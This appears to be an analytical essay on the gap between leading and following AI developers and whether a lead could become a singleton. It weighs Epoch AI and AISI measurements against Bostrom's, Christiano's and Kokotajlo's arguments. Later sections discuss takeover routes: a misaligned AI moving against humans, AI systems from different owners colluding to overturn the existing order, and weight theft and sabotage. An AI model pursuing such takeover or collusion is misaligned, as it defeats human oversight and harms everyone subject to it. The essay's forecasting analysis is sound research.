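| A newer Chinese open model, GLM-5.3, at hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | 2.8 to 3.4 |
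| Chinese models behind American ones on the ECI, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | 3.4 (range 2 to 11) |

The seven weeks are for individual models, and a company can stay ahead when one of its models replaces another, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models. But GPT-4 stayed at the top for a year, while the second-longest stay, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

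The four-month figure favors the followers because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of reruns on resampled benchmark scores. If the open model has to score higher outright, the gap is six months. Open models also trailed by an average of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which a frontier rising by 14 points a year takes nearly seven months to gain. At 5 points per doubling, the leader's time horizon would be about three times as long as the follower's, rather than twice.

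AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its tests show followers catching up. Epoch AI's October figure of 6 to 7 months comes from different tests and doesn't show whether the gap has since widened again.

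Every row except the first measures the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if both developers follow the same curve, but the forward gap is longer if the leader has just jumped ahead. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had a backward gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months in July 2026. For the forward gap, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview about 9 to 11 months after its launch. That projection is shaky because Anthropic had published only its own AECI score for Mythos, which scaling01 had to convert. But the UK and US governments' AI institutes also found a large gap when they tested Kimi K3 on hacking.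 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the best American models.

### Models the public can't use

These comparisons include only models that outsiders can test, so they may miss part of a leader's advantage. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff got access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. One of the unreleased models METR examined had been finished for about three months by the time METR's work with its developer ended. If time horizons double every four months, a hidden three-month lead would multiply the ratio of the leader's time horizon to a rival's by about 1.7.

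Rivals also delay releasing their models, and if every developer waits three months, the gap between public releases matches the real one. The hidden part of the lead is only the extra time the leader waits compared with its rivals. This is probably larger between closed and open developers than among closed ones, because American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, which scaling01 thinks could add a month.

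Public benchmarks can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Applying that factor to Epoch's four months would give nearly eight months. Some of the difference may come from poor hosting by the outside companies that run open models for private tests, which can lower the models' scores.

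### Copying against compute

Followers have often copied a breakthrough within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first strong open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new method, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. The lead is therefore larger than average just after a breakthrough and smaller than average later on.

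Followers can also train on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to other models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute. Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs, but they move in both directions, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Theft could spread methods faster than any of these, but victims don't always notice it, so nobody knows how much it has contributed.

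The leaders' main advantage is compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models) combined. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a tenfold gap is a one-year lead. If copying and distillation together make up for a factor of five, the remaining factor of two is a lead of 3.6 months. That is close to the measured gap between open and closed models, although the five is only a guess at what "several times" means. The same ratio gives a longer lead when growth is slower. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, as it might if AI companies' spending stopped rising, a factor of two would be a six-month lead.

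Epoch AI doubts that followers can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Because of export controls and China's difficulty in making advanced chips, it also doesn't expect the gap between American and Chinese AI to narrow much in the next two or three years. Secrecy could widen the gap, because a company that keeps its best model to itself prevents rivals from training on that model's answers, though it gives up sales that would have paid for more compute.

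AI-run research might lengthen leads the most, because the company with the best models and the most chips can run more and better AI researchers than its rivals. It would also make secrets easier to keep. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply if humans no longer knew the important methods. In that case, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, might outgrow the world if others didn't attack it or cut off its trade.

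But this advantage would probably arrive late. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, Grace pointed out that until a system contributes most of its own improvement, most of it comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The evidence that one company is already pulling away is weak. In scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic gains 25 ECI points a year, compared with 16 for Zhipu AI and 14 for OpenAI, but Anthropic's figure falls to 18 without Mythos Preview.

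### Why a ratio of scores isn't a ratio of power

In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has an ECI of 159.4 and the open model Kimi K2.6 has 151.6. By the 5-point rule, the leader's time horizon is 2.9 times as long, but this doesn't measure the leader's power over others.

How much work a developer can get from its models also depends on how many copies it can run. Extra chips help the leader, but a follower's model may be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates from advertised prices that, on hacking tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. On those tasks, a follower five months behind could do about 45 times as much work for the same money.

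Price doesn't matter when only one of the models can do the job. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. A model that stops there is useless to an attacker who needs something at step 32, so a small difference in skill can decide the outcome.

A model well behind the leader can still do serious damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but hadn't reached users. A better model protects Firefox users only if someone uses it to find and repair such flaws first. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare this kind of defence.

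A leader's starting size matters too. Commenting on Grace's post, Christiano calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He allowed for an exception if the relative value of different resources changed abruptly. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became worth more than almost everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this was unlikely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

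## Whether an advantage becomes a singleton, and when

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a lead of four to seven months over the nearest competitor, which matters little in most industries, could decide who governs the world if the industry is AI. He reasoned that if AI goes from human level to superintelligence quickly, one project will finish well ahead of the others, its lead will be decisive, and it will probably use that lead to form a singleton.

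### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom compared how long the transition to superintelligence might take with the usual gap between rival projects. In six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, the gaps were about 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, 4 each for satellites and intercontinental missiles, and 1 for human spaceflight. A transition lasting days or weeks would be shorter than any of these gaps, so the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else began. If the transition took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

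In between, the result depends on the shape of the curve. In Bostrom's example, the transition takes a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and very fast for the last three. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence three months before the follower's fast phase begins.

The second step has to account for rivals copying the leader. Bostrom compared a follower to a cyclist sheltered from the wind by the rider in front. A cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, and a project that is too far behind may be unable to understand or use the leader's discoveries. The leader might also use its AI to guard its secrets or sabotage its rivals. Bostrom thought even a rival who could watch the leader closely might need many months to switch to the leader's method. A commenter on Grace's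 summary of the chapter didn't see why, since anyone with the leader's code could run it. That seems right if the rival has the code and enough chips, but watching a project is much less useful than having its code.

For the third step, Bostrom asked what might stop the holder of a decisive advantage from taking over. Governments rarely risk everything they have for a chance at much more. Members of a group that seizes power have to worry that a smaller group among them will then seize it from the rest. Conquest also takes lives and money. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter, explains why these restraints might not apply to an AI. It could be willing to take large risks for more resources, and a unified system has no factions. Conquest could also become less deadly and expensive for human leaders. Bostrom imagined a country so far ahead that it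 could disarm all others without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily.

Critics have mostly disputed the first step. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes Hanson's objection that "intelligence" is just a name for having many good mental tools, so there is no single place to improve it. Hanson therefore couldn't see how one project could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might stall AI research, leaving computers about as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge.

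### Could a slower transition have the same result?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project might gain such an advantage without a sudden jump in AI progress. He assumed that AI would change the world like the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, and gave a probability of at least 30% that one project would still get far enough ahead to take over the world if it chose to.

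Kokotajlo started from military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, because a single ironclad steamship could defeat a fleet of them. He believed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier, though he noted that he is not a historian. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years, and leads of that length are common in technology. A project could keep such a lead by funding itself with investors' money and keeping its discoveries secret, while using everything its rivals publish.

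A few months later he found a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a leader has 90 secret ideas and its rival finds 30 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the rival starts finding 300 a year, the same 90 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead, and it would need 900 to stay three years ahead.

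Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway. If one enters three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. This represents projects that rely only on their own discoveries. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, representing progress that everyone can use, the time gap shrinks dramatically. The review concludes that the original argument was wrong, and in the discussion below it Kokotajlo said that the corrected version comes close to the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage.

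The argument can still work if the leader makes most of its own progress. Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year transition would probably have enough. If the world were changing roughly 50 to 90 times as fast as it did in the industrial era, today's gaps of four to seven months would contain 30 years of industrial-era progress. But those gaps are between AI models, and a company can be seven months ahead in AI without being ahead in ships, factories or soldiers.

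### Is AI an exception?

In his contribution to Grace's post, Christiano replies to Bostrom that new technologies don't usually let small groups take over. A small group with a better method still does less research than everyone else combined. It normally sells or leases its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. In wartime, countries have reasons not to share, but allies pool their technology until only a handful of factions are left. Anyone who expects AI to be different therefore has to explain why.

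Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. If the changes were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He thought a company that became dominant by producing things would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start taking everyone else's.

Both men therefore think the outcome depends on speed, and they disagree more about companies than about countries. The review quotes Christiano as saying that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less time as growth accelerated. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He argued that a company would not need to defeat the American government if it could capture that government through lobbying, activism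 and some dirty tricks, all made more effective by AI.

Commenters on Grace's post raised the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, which began with a few hundred men each. Others pointed out that European diseases killed huge numbers of people and that many local enemies of the two empires joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would look for local allies too. The example shows that a small force can take over a far larger society, but it is weak evidence about what superior technology can achieve, because disease and local allies helped the Spanish so much.

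### Obstacles for the leader

Nuclear weapons make it much harder to turn a technological lead into control. A state that can destroy the leader's cities can refuse the leader's orders, so the leader would not yet be a singleton. As an invented example, suppose a rival has 500 warheads, and the number that would get through halves each time the leader's capability doubles relative to the rival's. A lead of one doubling would let 250 through, and a lead of eight would still let through about two. A four-month lead is one doubling if the doubling time is four months, and about eight if it is two weeks. Moderate growth would therefore leave deterrence intact unless the leader found a way to disable the weapons or win over the people who control them, while extreme growth might overcome it.

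Rivals could also attack the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state racing for superiority threatens the others whether it loses control of its AI or keeps it. Other states might therefore threaten sabotage, from covertly spoiling training runs to destroying data centres. The three writers compare the resulting standoff to mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares attack because both would be destroyed.

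The threat works only if rivals notice an advance in time. A giant data centre is easy to see, but a software improvement on existing chips is not, and Bostrom warned that intelligence agencies might miss an approaching breakthrough. He also thought a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it couldn't acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. A host with nuclear weapons would therefore be much safer.

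A rival could stay close to the leader through theft, which is easier than sabotage. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, but that poor security at American AI companies gives China a clear way to compete. In the *AI 2027* scenario, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, China steals the weights of the leading American model (the numbers that make up a trained model) and stays nearly level in the race that follows.

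A stolen model is less useful when progress is fast. A thief who needs four months to steal a model and get it running starts one doubling behind if capability doubles every four months, and four doublings behind if it doubles every month. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up far less than research, because people and institutions would still be doing them. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. But AI could make spies better at their work, and a thief who steals a model every month would never be far behind.

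Followers could also pool their efforts. If a leader did 30% of the world's AI research and five followers did 14% each, the followers together would do more than twice as much as the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that they would manage it, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face, which makes it harder to pool than trade is. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project, so it could gain the decisive advantage. A singleton governed by a broad coalition would still answer to far more people than one governed by a company.

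A leader in software would still need weapons, robots and factories, or the cooperation of people who have them, to control territory. In *AI 2027*, a hostile AI can't move against humans until about two years after superintelligence arrives, when it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If each doubling of physical capital takes about a year, as Davidson estimated, a project's rivals might have several years to respond even after an overnight breakthrough in software.

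They would have less time if the leader took over existing institutions, as in Kokotajlo's example of capturing a government. But a leader that seizes power may not keep it. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks whether a military coup that held power for only a few days should count as a decisive strategic advantage. Such a coup wouldn't create a singleton, because a singleton must be able to defend its position.

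### The atomic bomb as a test case

People often compare superintelligence to the atomic bomb. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says experts and officials regularly draw lessons from the Manhattan Project and the years when only the United States had the bomb. That monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, far longer than any current lead in AI, but it didn't produce a singleton.

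The United States considered several ways of using its nuclear monopoly. Dialogue Review reports that the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, as did the mathematician John von Neumann. The government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946. Under the plan, a United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium, and the great powers would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that America's allies could outvote him.

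Historians and commentators disagree about whether America's nuclear monopoly was a decisive advantage. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thought it probably was, and that the United States could have stopped the Soviet programme but chose not to. Another commenter guessed that killing millions would have been politically unacceptable except in self-defence, and added that whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on the holder's values. Blackwell, in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, reviews a book by the political scientist George Quester on why America let its monopoly lapse.

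The case is good evidence for Bostrom's caution about his third step, because a government may decline to use an advantage or may want something short of world rule. It is weaker evidence about the first two steps, because AI differs from the bomb in ways that affect how a lead grows. An atomic bomb can't help design a better one, so the American lead was bound to shrink once the Soviet Union had the bomb too. AI might help design better AI and so widen its owner's lead. The need for a chain reaction also makes it hard to build a slightly worse bomb, so countries either had the weapon or didn't. AI improves in steps, and a follower can do a great deal with last year's model.

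The comparison with the Manhattan Project is more useful for judging who would be in charge. Bostrom noted that the project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly builders and plant operators, but that the American government controlled it. He expected states to nationalise any AI project that seemed close to success. If they did, the relevant lead would be between countries, and that has been much longer than the time a single model usually stays ahead of the others. Governments would also bring armies and tax revenue, which an AI company would otherwise need years to acquire. Christiano found a decisive advantage plausible in that situation.

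### Routes that need no dominant lead

States could form a singleton by agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the Baruch plan as a precedent. They note that many proposals for controlling nuclear energy began with its use for both power and weapons, and the same is true of AI. A more recent proposal is "AI 2040", a plan by Kokotajlo and others for delaying superintelligence. According to Lawfare, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about AI research under this plan, so that neither feels it has to race.

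Such an agreement would become a singleton only if a joint body could enforce its decisions against both countries and also controlled much more than AI. Without that enforcement, either country could still walk away. The two countries would also have serious difficulty trusting each other. Bostrom recalls that in 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, because the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows.

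A merger could also come much later, after a long period with several strong powers. If none could defeat the others, they might tire of paying for arms races and gradually hand authority to a common government. Bostrom cites the long trend towards larger political units in support of his singleton hypothesis, but that trend would fit gradual merger as well as it fits conquest. Such a merger doesn't require superintelligence, though AI might help by making it easier to check that each side kept its promises.

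AI systems might also take control themselves, even if no company or country were far ahead. Grace points out that AI as a whole could become far more capable than humanity without anyone gaining a strategic advantage, because different people would control different copies. That no longer holds if the copies work together. In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo described powerful AI systems from different owners forming a coalition and overturning the existing order, much as human revolutionaries would.

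Even that would not necessarily produce a singleton, because AI systems with conflicting aims could divide the world between them or fight over it. An AI singleton would not have to destroy every other AI. One commenter on Grace's post argued that it could let others develop freely as long as it limited how powerful they became.

### What faster growth changes

The table compares these routes in a world where AI capability doubles faster and faster with one where the doubling time stays at several months.

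| Route to a singleton | Effect of faster growth | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One project or country outruns the rest | More likely | The same lead in months contains more progress, and rivals have less time to respond |
| AI systems take control | More likely | People have less time to find and correct dangerous aims before AI does most of the work |
| Several powers merge after a long balance | Less likely | The balance is more likely to break before they merge |
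| States agree on a common authority | Unclear | The danger is more obvious, but there is less time to negotiate and build ways of checking compliance |

The first row assumes that the leader produces enough of its progress itself to maintain its lead in months. If nearly all its progress comes from ideas that everyone can use, faster growth shortens that lead, and the faster growth and shorter lead can cancel out.

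The chance of an agreement depends heavily on whether governments can see the acceleration early. If models improve visibly for several years before superintelligence, governments may be frightened enough to negotiate while they still have time, but if the fastest growth happens over a few months inside one company, the other side may hear about it too late. Rapid progress also gives rivals a stronger reason to sabotage the leader, but a smaller chance of doing so in time.

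### Putting a date on a singleton

None of these forecasters appears to have published a probability that a singleton will exist by a given year. Bostrom thinks one will probably form eventually but gives no date. Kokotajlo's estimate of at least 30% also had no date and covered only the ability to take over, and he later withdrew the argument behind it.

*AI 2027* comes closest to dating a singleton. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030. If developers align it successfully, power passes to a few dozen technology executives and American officials, who are too divided to form a crushing dictatorship. The first outcome could be a singleton, but the second might not be. *AI 2027* is a scenario, however, and doesn't give either ending a probability. Christiano's November 2026 warning of an AI takeover also has a date, but he doesn't say that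 one agency would end up in charge.

A forecaster can use growth curves to make a dated estimate. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, she thinks two curves are equally likely. For each one, she estimates the chance of superintelligence by 2030 and the chance that it would then lead to a singleton.

| | Fast curve | Slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that this is the right curve | 50% | 50% |
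| Superintelligence by 2030 on this curve | 90% | 30% |
| Such a superintelligence leads to a singleton | 30% | 10% |
| All three together | 13.5% | 1.5% |

The total is 15%, and nine-tenths of it comes from the fast curve. If she averaged each row first, she would get a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and a 20% chance that it leads to a singleton, which multiply to 12%. That is too low because both chances are higher on the fast curve. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, the fast curve is three times as likely as the slow one to be right. The chance that it leads to a singleton is then 25%, and 60% of 25% is 15%.

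Her estimate would rise to 27% if she became certain of the fast curve and fall to 3% if she became certain of the slow one. But her view of what happens after superintelligence matters just as much. If she keeps both curves at 50% and lowers the 30% in the fast column to 5%, the total falls to just under 4%. If she raises it to 60% instead, the total rises to 28.5%. Two people could therefore agree about AI progress and still give very different chances of a singleton, because one expects deterrence and copying to hold the leader back and the other doesn't.

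The 2030 date in the 15% estimate applies to superintelligence, not to the singleton. A leader might need years after that to build weapons and factories or to win over governments. If she thought a third of these singletons would form only after 2035, the chance of one forming this way by 2035 would be 10%. To get the total chance by 2035, she would have to add singletons that follow a superintelligence built after 2030 and any that states create by agreement without superintelligence.
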